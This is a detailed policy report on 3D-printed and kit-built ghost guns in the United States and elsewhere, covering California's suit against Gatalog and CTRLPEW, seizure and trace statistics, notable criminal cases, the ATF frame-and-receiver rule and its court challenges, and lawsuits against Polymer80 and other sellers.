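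The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the defendants offered files for more than 150 designs. Over 130 of these were for guns, mostly frames or receivers, and the rest included conversion devices, silencers and large magazines. The complaint also alleges that Gatalog tested designs, required its leaders' approval before release, took donations, and earned money from merchandise and from links to equipment sellers. Two of the defendants allegedly also run a company that sells the matching parts. If this is right, Gatalog not only shared files but also gave inexperienced makers some assurance that the designs would work.

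An analyst in the attorney general's office downloaded the files in June 2024, March 2025 and January 2026 from an internet address in California. The download pages did not request a licence or block visitors from the state. California's ban was in force throughout, so passing it did not by itself change what these publishers offered. Defense Distributed had responded to New Jersey's law by screening its visitors. The two cases differ in several ways, including New Jersey's criminal penalties, but they suggest that a ban's effect on a publisher depends a good deal on whether the publisher is willing to comply.

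Investigators then tested one of the designs. They printed three pistol frames, which took about seven and a half hours each, and an agent spent another hour assembling one of them into a working handgun with commercially available parts. This is good evidence that the files work, but weaker evidence for the attorney general's claim that assembly is easy even for novices, because the agent was a special agent supervisor at the state's Bureau of Firearms.

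CTRLPEW sued Bonta in federal court in Florida on 11 February, five days after California filed its case (Bloomberg Government, *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge*, 2026). CTRLPEW asked for a temporary order on free-speech grounds, and the judge refused on 27 February. According to Defense Distributed, the judge found the Third Circuit's approach "persuasive", applied its five factors and concluded that the complaint had too few facts to satisfy them. The Third Circuit's ruling for New Jersey, then two weeks old, thus helped California even though it did not bind the Florida court.

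CTRLPEW filed a longer complaint on 1 May with much of the detail that Defense Distributed had omitted. CTRLPEW describes its models as "digital sculptures" that contain geometry and no machine instructions. It says users rotate them, compare designs and look for hidden jokes, and must use separate software and make many decisions of their own before they can produce anything. One model is a pistol frame covered with satire about Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, including a cartoon portrait and a pun on serial numbers.

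A court might well find that frame expressive. The argument is weaker for a plain frame that comes with recommended printer settings and a list of parts to buy, and California alleges that most of Gatalog's packages include printing instructions. But the more California relies on written instructions and other prose, the less the Third Circuit's reasoning about functional code will help it. New Jersey's offence covers only digital models, whereas CTRLPEW says that California is also pursuing guides, commentary and web pages. The word "promotes" could extend the 2026 provision to a person who merely praises home gunmaking.

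The other main objection from CTRLPEW and Alexander Holladay, its manager and a fellow defendant in California, is that the state is in effect deciding what Floridians may publish. They say they published everything from Florida, aimed none of it at a particular state, and put much of it online years before the 2026 provisions existed. Officials say in their own complaint that the defendants sent files into California, accepted donations from there and offered a design specifically for Californians. The design's instructions described it as legal in the state, but officials dispute this, saying the maker would need a manufacturer's licence to print it.

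By 1 May California had asked the San Francisco court for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the alleged distribution while the case continues. Holladay says that he has stopped publishing new gun designs. Another plaintiff, a Florida man with a legally made gun that keeps breaking, says that he cannot get a reinforced part that Holladay designed but has not released. Both have an interest in showing that the suit harmed them. But if Holladay's account is true, California's lawsuit stopped him from publishing new designs, which the state's ban had not done in three years. The lawsuit also stopped him from publishing to people in states where sharing the files is legal.

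### Hosts and people who keep files

Gatalog's site linked to profiles on Odysee, a video and file-sharing platform, where visitors downloaded the files. California did not sue Odysee. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally shields platforms from state-law claims over material that their users post, so officials often have to persuade hosts instead. In 2018 New Jersey's attorney general urged Defense Distributed's internet providers to drop it. In 2025 the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, asked Thingiverse to do more about gun files, and that July the site responded by announcing automated screening of uploads to better enforce a policy against such files that it has had since 2012.

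Persuasion works best on companies with little interest in guns, such as Thingiverse. Platforms that attract users by promising not to remove content have more reason to refuse. An injunction against a publisher could put more pressure on these platforms. According to CTRLPEW, California told the court that it might need to enforce such an injunction through internet providers and social media platforms.

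Some governments also punish people for keeping gun files, whether or not they share them. In 2015 New South Wales, Australia, made it an offence to possess a digital blueprint for making a gun on a 3D printer or computer-controlled mill, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. People have a defence if they did not know about the file, or if they received it unasked and promptly tried to get rid of it. Courts have convicted people under this law. Canada adopted a narrower offence in December 2023. Prosecutors there must prove that a person possessed or accessed the file to make or traffic guns, and the maximum sentence is ten years.

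| Law | What it forbids | Who falls outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New Jersey, 2018 | Distributing printable gun models to unlicensed people in the state | People who receive or keep a file |
| California, 2023 and 2026 | Knowingly distributing gun code to most people in the state; promoting or facilitating unlawful gunmaking | People who only keep a file |
| New South Wales, 2015 | Possessing a digital blueprint for a gun | People with authorisation, or with one of the defences |
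| Canada, 2023 | Possessing or accessing a gun file in order to make or traffic guns | People with no provable plan to do either |

The New South Wales law is the easiest of these to use against someone whose computer police have already seized. Police do not need to find the publisher, prove that the person shared the file or wait for a finished gun. The law is much less likely to affect someone police have no reason to search, because downloading a file at home leaves little for an outsider to notice. People who downloaded the Liberator only out of curiosity would also have to delete the file or face prosecution. Canada's requirement of a purpose spares most of them, but it gives police more to prove about a suspect who has a file and a printer and has not yet made anything.

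State laws against distribution are most useful against publishers like Gatalog, whose names, companies and income a court can reach. They do little about an anonymous person who uploads from abroad or friends who share a memory card, even though New Jersey's definition clearly covers the card. They also target whoever supplies the file, but a person who draws a frame alone has no supplier, and one who gets a shape from an AI model has a supplier that neither legislature had in mind. Rules for printers, such as the California law described in *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026), apply after a person has the file, regardless of where it came from.

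## What seizures and criminal cases show about printed guns, 2019 to 2026

Lawmakers passed file bans and printer rules because they expected printed guns to turn up in crime increasingly often. Police seizures, federal trace data and several hundred criminal cases that researchers and reporters have collected all point to a steep rise from almost nothing since about 2020.

### From single-shot pistols to the FGC-9

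The Liberator fired one round at a time and could break when fired. Designers have since found two ways to make repeating guns. Some print only the frame or receiver and add factory-made parts, which can produce a gun as good as a bought one. Others design hybrids, which combine printed parts with ordinary metal goods that the law does not treat as gun parts. *The emergence of 3D-printed firearms* (Schaufelbühl, Florquin and colleagues, 2024) covers 186 cases from 2014 to August 2023. Guns with printed frames or receivers appeared in 87 of them, hybrids in 64, and mostly plastic guns like the Liberator in 14.

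The choice between the two depends a lot on local law. Most of the printed-frame guns in the 186 cases came from the United States, where the other parts are easy to buy. German and Swiss law requires serial numbers on parts such as the barrel, and Britain bans unapproved possession of any gun component. A printed frame is not much use without the other parts, which are hard to get legally in these countries.

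The FGC-9, released in 2020, removed that obstacle. It is a semi-automatic carbine, a short gun that reloads itself after each shot. According to *Printing Terror*, a study of far-right cases published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, European law regulates none of the gun's parts. Its manual was written for readers outside the United States. Making one is still a crime in most of Europe, but makers can now get the parts without dealing with the gun trade. European governments have therefore lost a control they relied on, though they still control ammunition.

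The FGC-9 appeared in 46 of the 64 hybrid cases. Police in Australia seize it more often than any other printed gun, according to *Daring AM*, a column on the trade site 3DPrint.com. Rebels in Myanmar have used it against the army. One of its designers, who was not a neutral judge, called it the easiest and most reliable home-made gun of its type. A motivated person can still fail to print a gun. One British extremist tried and produced nothing that resembled a firearm, though a court still convicted him of terrorism offences.

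Jacob Duygu designed the FGC-9 under the name JStark1809 out of frustration with European gun laws, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *The Growing Threat of 3D-Printed Firearms in Far Right Networks* (2025). FGC stands for "Fuck Gun Control". Duygu, who died in 2021, endorsed right-wing terrorism several times. But many prominent designers have denounced extremists' use of printed guns, and most people who share the design files are hobbyists or gun-rights supporters.

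Duygu also founded Deterrence Dispensed, a network of designers associated with the Gatalog, which California is suing. Its main rival is DEFCAD, Defense Distributed's file site. *Lawsuits, Rivalries, and Trolls* (Basra, 2024) describes a bitter dispute between them over money and credit. DEFCAD admits only US citizens and residents and charges them at least $60 a year. The Gatalog is free and accuses Cody Wilson of profiting from other people's designs, while Wilson says the Gatalog also wants to make money from its users. In September 2024, Matthew Larosiere sued Wilson and DEFCAD for copyright infringement.

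These disputes have given outsiders useful information. Everytown had earlier brought its own copyright suit after designers put its name and logo on gun magazines. Court files from that case showed that the Gatalog had registered as a nonprofit corporation with named directors, which is more organised than the collection of hobbyists Larosiere described.

### What American police count

The main national figures are ATF's trace data, which combine printed and kit guns. The number of privately made guns in the data rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 27,490 in 2023. ABC News was still citing the 2023 total in June 2026.

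ATF's total also includes conversion devices, which are not guns. Police submitted 5,816 of them in 2023, up from 658 in 2019. Without them, the total falls from about 24,300 in 2022 to about 21,700 in 2023. The number of home-made guns reaching ATF may therefore have begun to drop while the full total was still rising slightly. The size of the drop is uncertain because ATF's breakdown by weapon type lists fewer conversion devices than its separate count of them.

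A few large seizures can also distort these numbers. North Dakota's police submitted 17 privately made weapons in the five years to 2021 and 998 in the next two years. ATF counted 980 conversion devices from the state between 2019 and 2023, so these devices must account for nearly all of the increase. Most of them probably came from one or two large seizures.

The tracing data omit many guns. Only about 55 per cent of American police agencies used the tracing system in 2024, according to the Justice Department, and ATF believes that police hold many more privately made guns than they report. Officers have also learned to recognise these guns, which explains part of the recorded rise. In August 2024 ATF changed the system to make printed guns easier to report. Later national figures should therefore show more about printing, but part of any sudden increase will be due to this change.

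ATF calls all of these "crime guns", but police linked only about 6 per cent of the 92,702 traced from 2017 to 2023 to homicides, attempted homicides or other violent crimes. Illegal possession was far more common. The true share is probably higher, because police may seize a gun for illegal possession without knowing that it was used in a shooting.

City records give a better idea of how many guns are printed. Everytown found 20 cities whose police had tracked printed guns for five years. WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025) reported that those cities recovered 32 in 2020 and 325 in 2024. New York City's count rose from 33 to 123 in one year. The 20 cities stayed the same, so the increase cannot come from adding cities, though better-trained officers may explain some of it. Printed guns are still rare among the guns police find. Everytown's full dataset has 349,322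 recovered guns of all kinds, from about 50 cities over five years.

The Daily Record's *Gun safety advocates warn of surge in untraceable 3D-printed weapons in US* (2025) reports that Nick Suplina of Everytown sees printed guns following the same early growth as kit guns. The comparison is reasonable but rests on small numbers, and kits have since declined. Everytown for Gun Safety's *Everytown Releases Annual Crime Gun Recovery Report* (2025) found that police recovered 43 per cent fewer guns made from Polymer80 kits in 2024 than in 2022, and attributes the drop to lawsuits and new rules for kits. Some people who would once have bought a kit may now print a frame, but city totals cannot show whether people have switched.

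Conversion devices are a bigger problem by number. Twenty-eight cities reported more than 1,100 devices for Glock pistols in 2024, including both metal and printed ones. Timothy Watson of West Virginia sold more than 600 printed devices online, disguised as household items, before his arrest in 2020.

Teenagers can get a printer far more easily than a gun from a shop. New York police told CBS News (*Radical gun rights movement "3D2A" and 3D printers spark rapid rise*) that they find more than 20 per cent of printed guns with people under 18 or in their homes. Nationally, under-18s held 6 per cent of the privately made weapons traced in 2022 and 2023 for which ATF knew the holder's age. The gap between the two figures may be misleading, because they cover different places and different mixes of weapons.

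More recent New York figures do not separate printed guns from kits. Hernandez (2026) reported in *NYPD* that the city's police had seized 3,259 guns by 11 August 2026, of which 199 (about 6 per cent) were ghost guns.

### Collections of cases around the world

Few governments publish national counts of printed guns, so researchers have compiled lists from news reports, court papers and police statements. *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism*, from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, draws on a worldwide list much like that of Schaufelbühl and colleagues. Another *Daring AM* column gives 3DPrint.com's own count of arrests. *Buy It, Steal It, Print It*, by Pauwels and Herbach, starts with right-wing extremists in Europe rather than with printed guns, and covers every way they had obtained guns, including theft and legal purchase.

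| Collection | What it counts | Period | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schaufelbühl and colleagues | Seizures, shootings, sales and other events | 2014 to August 2023 | 186 cases |
| RSIS | Arrests, raids and discoveries | 2013 to March 2024 | 165 cases |
| *Daring AM* | Arrests | 2013 to mid-2024 | At least 342 arrests |
| *Printing Terror* | Far-right cases, including people who only had files | 2017 to June 2024 | 35 cases |
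| Pauwels and Herbach | European right-wing extremists acquiring guns of any kind | 2019 to 2024 | 118 cases |

These totals cannot be added together, because the same event may appear in several lists and one raid can lead to several arrests. The cases mostly show what people managed with downloaded files, videos and advice from other hobbyists, so they are a useful baseline for judging what AI adds.

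Schaufelbühl and colleagues found fewer than ten cases a year until 2020 and a sharp rise from 2021. They attribute the rise partly to better designs and partly to police publicising more seizures. The growth may since have slowed, as 3DPrint.com counted 142 arrests in 2023 and 64 in the first half of 2024. In Ontario, police submitted five privately made guns to a provincial tracing programme in 2020 and 213 in 2023, but this count, like ATF's, includes all privately made guns, not just printed ones.

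The geographic spread of known cases partly reflects who publishes them. The 186 cases include 70 from the United States, 40 from Canada, 15 from Australia, and ten each from Britain and the Netherlands. The researchers searched mainly in English, German, Spanish and French, and found no cases from Africa. But GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, points out that a United Nations report in July 2024 identified al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, as already experimenting with printed weapons and drone parts. In Belgium, only two cases were publicly known when The Brussels Times reported on the subject in *3D printed weapons*, but the Flemish Peace Institute confirmed that there were others.

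Reports of anyone firing a printed gun are rare. Schaufelbühl and colleagues found eight, six of them American, and two involved ordinary guns with printed conversion devices. They could not tell whether people seldom fire printed guns or police seldom publicise such cases. News reports can also be wrong. After the 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, several outlets reported that the gunman had used partly printed guns. He had made some but did not use them in the attack, and the outlets later corrected their stories.

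Extremist cases are a small part of the total. *The Future is Now* (Basra, 2022) identified at least nine in Europe and Australia since 2019, including cases involving paramilitaries. *Printing Terror* found that far-right cases worldwide rose from four in 2020 to 11 in 2023. In 12 of its 35 cases, the suspect had only files. By comparison, Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) lists 45 terrorist attacks and 486 terrorism arrests reported by EU countries in 2025. Islamist groups have been slower to take up printed guns, but *Interest in 3D-Printed Firearms Rising Among Islamist Militants* (Dass, 2025) describes an Islamic State supporter posting manuals for a newer design.

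One explanation for where these cases occur is that people who cannot get an ordinary gun print one instead. Britain, with some of the world's strictest gun laws, had nine of the 35 far-right cases, more than any other country. David Pucino of the Giffords Law Center, which supports stricter gun laws, sees a similar pattern within the United States, with printed guns spreading fastest where the laws are strictest.

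But three of the nine British cases involved only files, which prosecutors there readily treat as terrorist material when the owner is an extremist. Of the 23 far-right cases worldwide in which someone tried to make or get a printed gun, at least six involved people who already had ordinary guns. Strict laws probably push some people towards printing, but the number of prosecutions exaggerates how many, because some of those laws also make printing easier to prosecute.

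### A killing, a basement workshop and a planned attack

On 4 December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, on a street in Manhattan. Commentators had warned of high-profile assassinations with printed guns since 2013, but six months before the killing *Printing Terror* noted that none had happened. Police say the killer probably used a printed gun. According to CBS News, prosecutors describe the weapon as a ghost gun with a 3D-printed silencer. Both descriptions fit a gun with a printed frame, but neither establishes who made it or how much skill that took.

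Police arrested the suspect, Luigi Mangione, five days later in Pennsylvania, after a McDonald's employee recognised him from published photographs. They did not have the gun until then, so a serial number could not have led them to him.

ATF gives a fuller account of a Wisconsin case. In October 2021 its agents and a local drug task force began investigating a man with a felony conviction who was selling home-made guns and trading them for methamphetamine. He worked in his basement with ordinary 3D printers. In a November search, investigators found designs on memory cards, printed frames and receivers, conversion devices, two silencers and a complete plastic pistol. The pistol worked, and an airport-standard metal detector did not detect it. ATF calls this the first documented police seizure of a working printed gun that such a detector could not find. The man pleaded guilty and was sentenced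 to 46 months in prison.

His conviction barred him from lawfully buying a gun, and printing let him avoid the background check that would have stopped him. But once he started selling, his safety depended on drug dealers and users keeping quiet, which was much riskier than owning a printer.

In March 2022, guards at Fort Bragg, an army base in North Carolina, picked a 23-year-old soldier's car for a random inspection and found a handgun. Searches of the car and his barracks room then uncovered a printed gun, two factory-type guns without serial numbers, white supremacist material and a document about his aim to "physically remove" as many Black and brown people as possible from four nearby counties. He could have bought a gun legally at the time, so a background check would not have stopped him. The inspection that did stop him was unrelated to printing. He served 18 months in prison.

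In September 2021, police in Adelaide, Australia, found an FGC-9 that a local man had made, along with ordinary guns, and alleged that he planned to attack an electrical substation. Prosecutors did not say publicly that he had wanted to advance white nationalism until his trial in May 2024, so anyone listing extremist cases before then would have had good reason to leave him out.

### How makers came to police attention

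Sales repeatedly exposed people making printed guns, though published accounts are too uneven to show how often. In Spain in 2020, investigators noticed someone offering printed guns and explosives online, and found a workshop with 19 printed pistol frames. In Germany the same year, a man tried to sell an FGC-9 to an undercover officer. According to the NYPD (2026), a 13-month undercover operation in Queens recovered 38 guns, including ghost guns.

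ATF's records suggest the same. Among its trafficking investigations of privately made guns that began between 2017 and 2021 and had a known trafficking channel, nearly two-thirds involved unlicensed dealing. About 12 per cent involved online marketplaces, and about the same share involved social media. But these figures reveal little about people who make a gun and keep it, because trafficking investigations cover people who move guns to others.

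Police found other makers by chance. In May 2022 police in Bradford, England, stopped a car and found a man transporting an FGC-9. He and two accomplices had been selling printed guns, and police searched one accomplice's house and found parts for many more. The three became the first people in Britain convicted of trying to supply printed guns to other criminals, and were sentenced to a combined 37 years in prison, according to The Conversation's *Gun control is dead and we killed it*. In New York State, officers checking on a man's welfare found three handguns with printed receivers.

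Some people drew attention to themselves through posts or threats. Police in Columbus, Ohio, were looking into extremism among current and former National Guard members when they found posts suggesting that two men were making and selling guns. One admitted selling at least four complete guns. The other, who had a finished bomb, received 71 months in prison. In Finland, four men who planned racist attacks posted videos of themselves testing FGC-9s. *Gen-Zs and Ghost Guns* (Dass, 2025) describes the arrest of a 13-year-old in Washington State who was accused of threatening a school shooting and whose 23 guns included several made with a printer.

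Cases rarely begin with a purchase of a printer or plastic, understandably, since millions of people buy them for other reasons. Transaction records can still help after an arrest. The case against Watson showed that one of his customers was Steven Carrillo, who had killed two people in attacks on security and police officers in California in 2020. But neither man's court documents established whether Carrillo had used one of Watson's devices in the attacks.

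Most people in these records sold guns, talked about them or carried them. Someone who prints a gun alone and leaves it in a drawer is much less likely to appear. Police also sometimes mistake printed guns for toys. If seizures double, the number of makers may have doubled, or police may have trained more officers and run more undercover operations. We can't tell which from seizure counts, because nobody knows what share of makers the police catch.

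Chance discoveries are more informative, because police did not choose the people involved for their interest in printing. If printed guns made up a growing share of all guns found in routine traffic stops, and officers' ability to recognise them stayed about the same, that would be good evidence that more people had them. Few police forces publish such detailed figures. *Ghost Guns and Crime*, which compares two Californian cities, begins by noting that very little is known about which kinds of home-made gun police recover or the crimes connected with them.

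## Rules for gun kits and their sellers, 2022 to 2026

The vast majority of the ghost guns that American police recovered between 2017 and 2023 came from kits, according to The Trace (2025), a news site on gun violence that receives grants from Everytown. Printed guns nonetheless attract most of the publicity. Kits are easier to regulate than printed guns. A kit company has a website, a bank account and a registered address, which make it much easier for officials to find than its customers.

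### How companies sold kits without checks

Federal gun law applies to the frame or receiver, so ATF had to decide when a block of plastic or metal became one. For years it told companies that certain partly finished frames did not yet qualify. Sellers called these "80 percent" frames, a marketing term with no legal meaning, and sold them without a licence, a serial number or a background check, often in kits with all the other parts of the gun.

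Some companies advertised the loophole. *California's Fight Against the Ghost Gun Crisis* (2024), by the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention, quotes one company that described its frame as "specifically designed to straddle the line" between a regulated firearm and an easy home project. The office also found that companies sold their products in bulk, and to minors who never had to show identification.

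Polymer80, which opened in California in 2013 and moved to Nevada a year later, dominated the business. It made more than 88 per cent of the ghost guns of identifiable origin recovered at American crime scenes from 2017 to 2021 (The Trace, 2024). Its best-known product was a pistol kit called "Buy Build Shoot". When ATF gave the kit to someone who had never seen it before, that person built a gun in 21 minutes.

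### What the 2022 rule changed

ATF's rule took effect on 24 August 2022 and expanded the definition of "firearm" to include a kit that a buyer can readily turn into a working gun. It also expanded the definition of "frame or receiver" to include a partly finished one that a buyer can readily complete. Anyone in the business of selling either now needs a licence, and must mark the product, run background checks on private buyers and keep records. A person who may lawfully own a gun can still buy a kit and finish it at home.

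The word "readily" causes most of the difficulty. ATF listed eight factors for judging it, including time, expertise, equipment and expense, but set no threshold for any of them. The rule excluded raw material that nobody could clearly identify as an unfinished gun part. ATF could also consider any templates, tools, instructions or advertising that came with a product, because these can make the same piece of plastic much easier to finish. The Congressional Research Service explained that the rule cancelled ATF's earlier decisions clearing part-finished frames, so companies could no longer rely on those decisions.

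The rule placed a modest burden on lawful buyers. Two Texans who challenged it said they would have to order through a licensed dealer, pay a $30 fee and spend extra time. The sellers had far more to lose. Tactical Machining did over 90 per cent of its business in items for making frames and guns at home, and Polymer80 told the court that its "corporate existence" was at stake, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *VanDerStok v. Garland* (2023).

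The rule has little effect on people who print a whole frame from a file, because they never buy a partly finished one. The Trace found that the rule "hardly made a splash" among people who print guns.

### The Supreme Court's decision and its limits

Gun owners and manufacturers sued shortly before the rule took effect. Judge Reed O'Connor, in Fort Worth, barred ATF from enforcing the rule against several of the companies, then struck it down for everyone in June 2023, ruling that ATF had exceeded its authority under the Gun Control Act. The Fifth Circuit largely agreed. The Supreme Court let ATF enforce the rule while the case continued, and in March 2025 it reversed the lower courts 7–2.

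Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, relied on how people talk about manufactured things, such as calling a newly bought IKEA table a table while it is still in pieces. The Act also counts a starter gun as a weapon, even though it normally fires blanks and needs work before it can fire a bullet. Polymer80's kit needed no more work than that, so the U.S. Supreme Court held that it was a weapon too. The majority applied the same reasoning to Polymer80's nearly finished frame.

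Justices Thomas and Alito dissented. Thomas made the serious textual point that Congress had covered weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire but had written nothing similar about frames. The majority answered that the Act requires serial numbers on the frames of some unfinished weapons, which would make little sense if an unfinished frame could never be a frame. A critic at the Independent Institute objected that courts normally read criminal laws narrowly, in the defendant's favour. The majority thought the Act was too clear for this principle to apply.

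The decision was narrow despite the large majority. The challengers argued that ATF could not regulate any kit or any unfinished frame, so the government could win by showing that the law covered one example of each. Gorsuch compared the harder cases to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. The Court did not say how incomplete or hard to assemble a kit must be before it no longer counts as a weapon. ATF conceded that it could not regulate a trigger or barrel sold separately. The Court also did not consider whether the rule was constitutional.

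### The Texas ruling of August 2026

The case then went back to O'Connor, and Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation pressed the constitutional claims. In *SAF Files Motion in Case Challenging ATF’s Frame and Receiver Rule* (2026), the foundation described the regulated parts as objects that were not yet firearms. O'Connor ruled for both plaintiffs on 17 August 2026 (Reuters, 2026).

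He found the rule too vague to satisfy the Fifth Amendment's due process guarantee. ATF could add to its eight factors, and neither a company nor a judge could tell how to weigh them, so the test relied on "guesswork and intuition". A fixed limit, such as a maximum number of minutes of work, would answer this complaint, but companies could then design each kit to take slightly longer.

The Second Amendment ruling would be harder for ATF to fix. The Supreme Court requires the government to show that a modern gun restriction resembles historical ones. The government cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. O'Connor replied that those laws were mainly meant to prevent accidents, and that Americans had a long tradition of making their own guns without regulation. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, makes the same objection to the rule.

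Eric Tirschwell of Everytown Law answered that nobody has a constitutional right "to buy or sell an untraceable ghost gun kit without a background check". He and O'Connor were describing different activities. The rule regulates companies that sell the parts but does not stop anyone from making a gun. A higher court would probably be more sympathetic to the rule if it saw it as regulating commerce rather than burdening gunsmithing.

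The injunction protects Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's current and future members. Josh C reports in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional* that it covers four of Defense Distributed's products, including a build kit and an unfinished receiver. Other manufacturers must still follow the rule, and state bans are unaffected. Even so, a single company can supply many guns, as Polymer80 did. Emma Brown, who runs the Giffords Law Center, warned in The Signal's *Federal judge strikes down Biden-era ‘ghost gun’ restrictions* (2026) that the ruling's logic would let people who are barred from owning guns get one without a background check.

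The Justice Department had defended the rule in the trial court even under President Trump, whose administration is generally friendlier to gun owners than Biden's was. That did not reliably indicate what it would do next. On 23 August it was still deciding whether to appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates’ trust* (2026). In CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* (2026), unnamed sources say the president ordered the department to accept defeat in a separate case over restrictions on firearms known as "gangster weapons".

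### Who needs a licence to sell guns

In 2024 ATF issued another rule, defining when someone who sells guns is "engaged in the business" and so needs a licence. Opponents said a person could be prosecuted for selling one gun, even to a relative, and that the only safe course would be to make every private sale through a dealer who runs background checks. Texas, three other states and several gun-rights groups sued. In June 2026 Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, another federal judge in Texas, threw out the rule, finding that ATF had tried to make law instead of interpreting it. Another court had reached a similar result in October 2025, and ATF had announced in April 2026 that it would repeal the rule.

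The loss probably matters less than either side suggested. The Trace reviewed more than 600 federal prosecutions for unlicensed dealing from 2022 to 2025 and concluded that the rule had not had its intended effect, as quoted in *The Trace Trots Out New Argument About Biden's 'Engaged in the Business'* (2026), from the gun-rights site Bearing Arms. ATF also showed little sign of pursuing ordinary private sellers, and prosecutors had concentrated on international trafficking, covert gun markets and ghost guns. They can still bring such cases, because the licence requirement comes from the statute. It still applies to someone who regularly makes and sells guns from a basement for profit, as it did before 2024.

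### Lawsuits against kit companies

Cities and states sued kit companies, mainly Polymer80, while the courts were still deciding what ATF could do.

| Where | Result for Polymer80 |
| --- | --- |
| Washington, D.C. | A judgment of more than $4 million for misleading customers about whether its products were legal, and a permanent ban on selling untraceable guns to residents |
| Los Angeles | A $5 million settlement; no kits for California customers without serial numbers and background checks |
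| Baltimore | A settlement of over $1.2 million; no sales, advertising or customer support for Maryland residents |
| Philadelphia | An agreement, which another large seller called JSD Supply joined, to stop selling kits in a wide area around the city for four years |

Some of the lawsuits did not depend on the definition of a firearm. The penalties in the Washington case were for false statements to consumers, according to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *AG Racine Wins Judgment Against Ghost Gun Manufacturer Polymer80*. The Los Angeles settlement terms, reported in Courthouse News' *Ghost gunmaker agrees to pay LA $5 million*, gave the city much the same protections as the federal rule and would stay in force even if the rule ended. Baltimore's settlement also required Polymer80 to stop its dealers in nearby states from selling kits to Maryland residents, according to a summary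 by NCJA, a criminal justice association.

By August 2024 Polymer80 had shut down. The Trace (2024) reported that its chief executive, Loran Kelley Jr., said the company was "getting sued left and right. Probably twice a month", but that he would return in some form. The company had had about 50 employees when ProPublica interviewed Kelley, who at the time had just won an early court victory over a ban in Nevada and predicted that such laws would not work. The settlements with Los Angeles, Baltimore and Philadelphia together cost the company and its founders $7.5 million, not counting the Washington penalty and their own legal bills.

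Kelley blamed the lawsuits, but Polymer80 had earlier told the Texas court that the federal rule threatened its existence. Both explanations are probably right. According to Tirschwell, lawsuits, state laws and local bans first shrank the market, and the ATF rule then closed it.

In January 2025, The Trace reported that at least four of 12 online retailers known for selling kits still offered them. A former ATF firearms expert thought these four were probably breaking the rule, although the Supreme Court had not yet ruled on it. The lawsuits had removed the largest supplier from the market, but smaller ones could keep selling until somebody sued or prosecuted them too.

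### The Ghost Gunner mill

Defense Distributed responded to the rule by concentrating on the Ghost Gunner, its tabletop mill. A buyer who starts with a plain block of metal does not need a part-finished frame, so the rule on frames no longer stops them.

California had already passed a law in 2022, AB 1621, that forbids the sale of computer-controlled mills whose sole or primary purpose is making guns. Defense Distributed challenged the law and lost in federal court that October, according to California Insider. A similar mill then went on sale in California under the name Coast Runner, in retro colours and with advertising aimed at creative people. San Diego County sued in May 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ghost Gunner company accused of rebranding ploy to dodge California ban* (2024).

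On 3 April 2025 a state court in San Diego ordered the companies to stop selling or advertising the Coast Runner in California while the case continued. The Giffords Law Center, which represents the state alongside the county, reports that the order also covers any "substantially similar" mill. According to Courthouse News, the judge thought the defendants had probably tried to evade the law by renaming the machine, and worded the order to cover further attempts.

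The main advantage of a test based on purpose is that it spares the owner of an ordinary workshop mill. But it also requires a court to judge a machine partly by its name, history and advertising. The Coast Runner was an easy case because it came from a company famous for guns. A manufacturer with no such history could sell an equally capable mill and leave its customers to find the gun files elsewhere.

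### Sellers of conversion devices

Conversion devices raise fewer questions of definition because they already count as machine guns, but their sellers are hard to find, and many are abroad. In September 2024 federal prosecutors in Massachusetts announced that they had seized more than 350 web domains used to sell conversion devices and silencers from China. Seizing a domain interrupts sales and may give investigators customer records, but a foreign seller can register a new one in minutes.

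Some officials have therefore targeted American companies. The California Department of Justice accuses certain firms of selling products for converting guns without warning customers that using them as intended is a crime. Chicago sued Glock in 2024, arguing that the company had wilfully ignored a design that makes its pistols easy to convert, and in September 2025 a judge allowed the case to go ahead (Chicago Tribune, 2025). If Chicago wins, Glock would have a strong financial reason to change the design. That would affect every conversion device made for the pistol, whether imported or printed at home, but not the pistols people already own.

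### Did pressure on sellers reduce recoveries?

California has the best figures on ghost guns. Its police recovered three in 2013, 1,572 in 2019 and nearly 11,000 in 2021. Between 2021 and 2023, annual recoveries fell by 23 per cent, while recoveries of guns with serial numbers fell by only 1.7 per cent. A general decline in crime or in police searches should have reduced both, so it cannot easily explain most of the drop in ghost guns.

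The timing is also consistent with the new rules having an effect, since the steepest fall came between the third and fourth quarters of 2022, just after they began. But the effects of the state and federal rules are hard to separate. Major parts of California's own legislation took effect in the middle of that year, the federal rule followed in August, and lawsuits were also under way. The California Office of Gun Violence Prevention credits the state's efforts, but its figures would look much the same if the federal rule had caused most of the fall.

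Figures from other cities help somewhat. The table compares recoveries in the first full year after the federal rule began with those in the year it began. Police gave some of the figures to The Trace, and cities supporting the rule gave others to the Supreme Court. Chicago's come from the Tribune.

| City | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | 436 | 400 | −8% |
| Philadelphia | 575 | 526 | −9% |
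| Washington, D.C. | 500 | 407 | −19% |
| Oakland | 354 | 305 | −14% |
| San Francisco | 224 | 195 | −13% |
| Boston | 104 | 86 | −17% |
| Newark | 64 | 39 | −39% |
| Pittsburgh | 54 | 21 | −61% |
| Chicago | About 400 | About 400 | Little or none |

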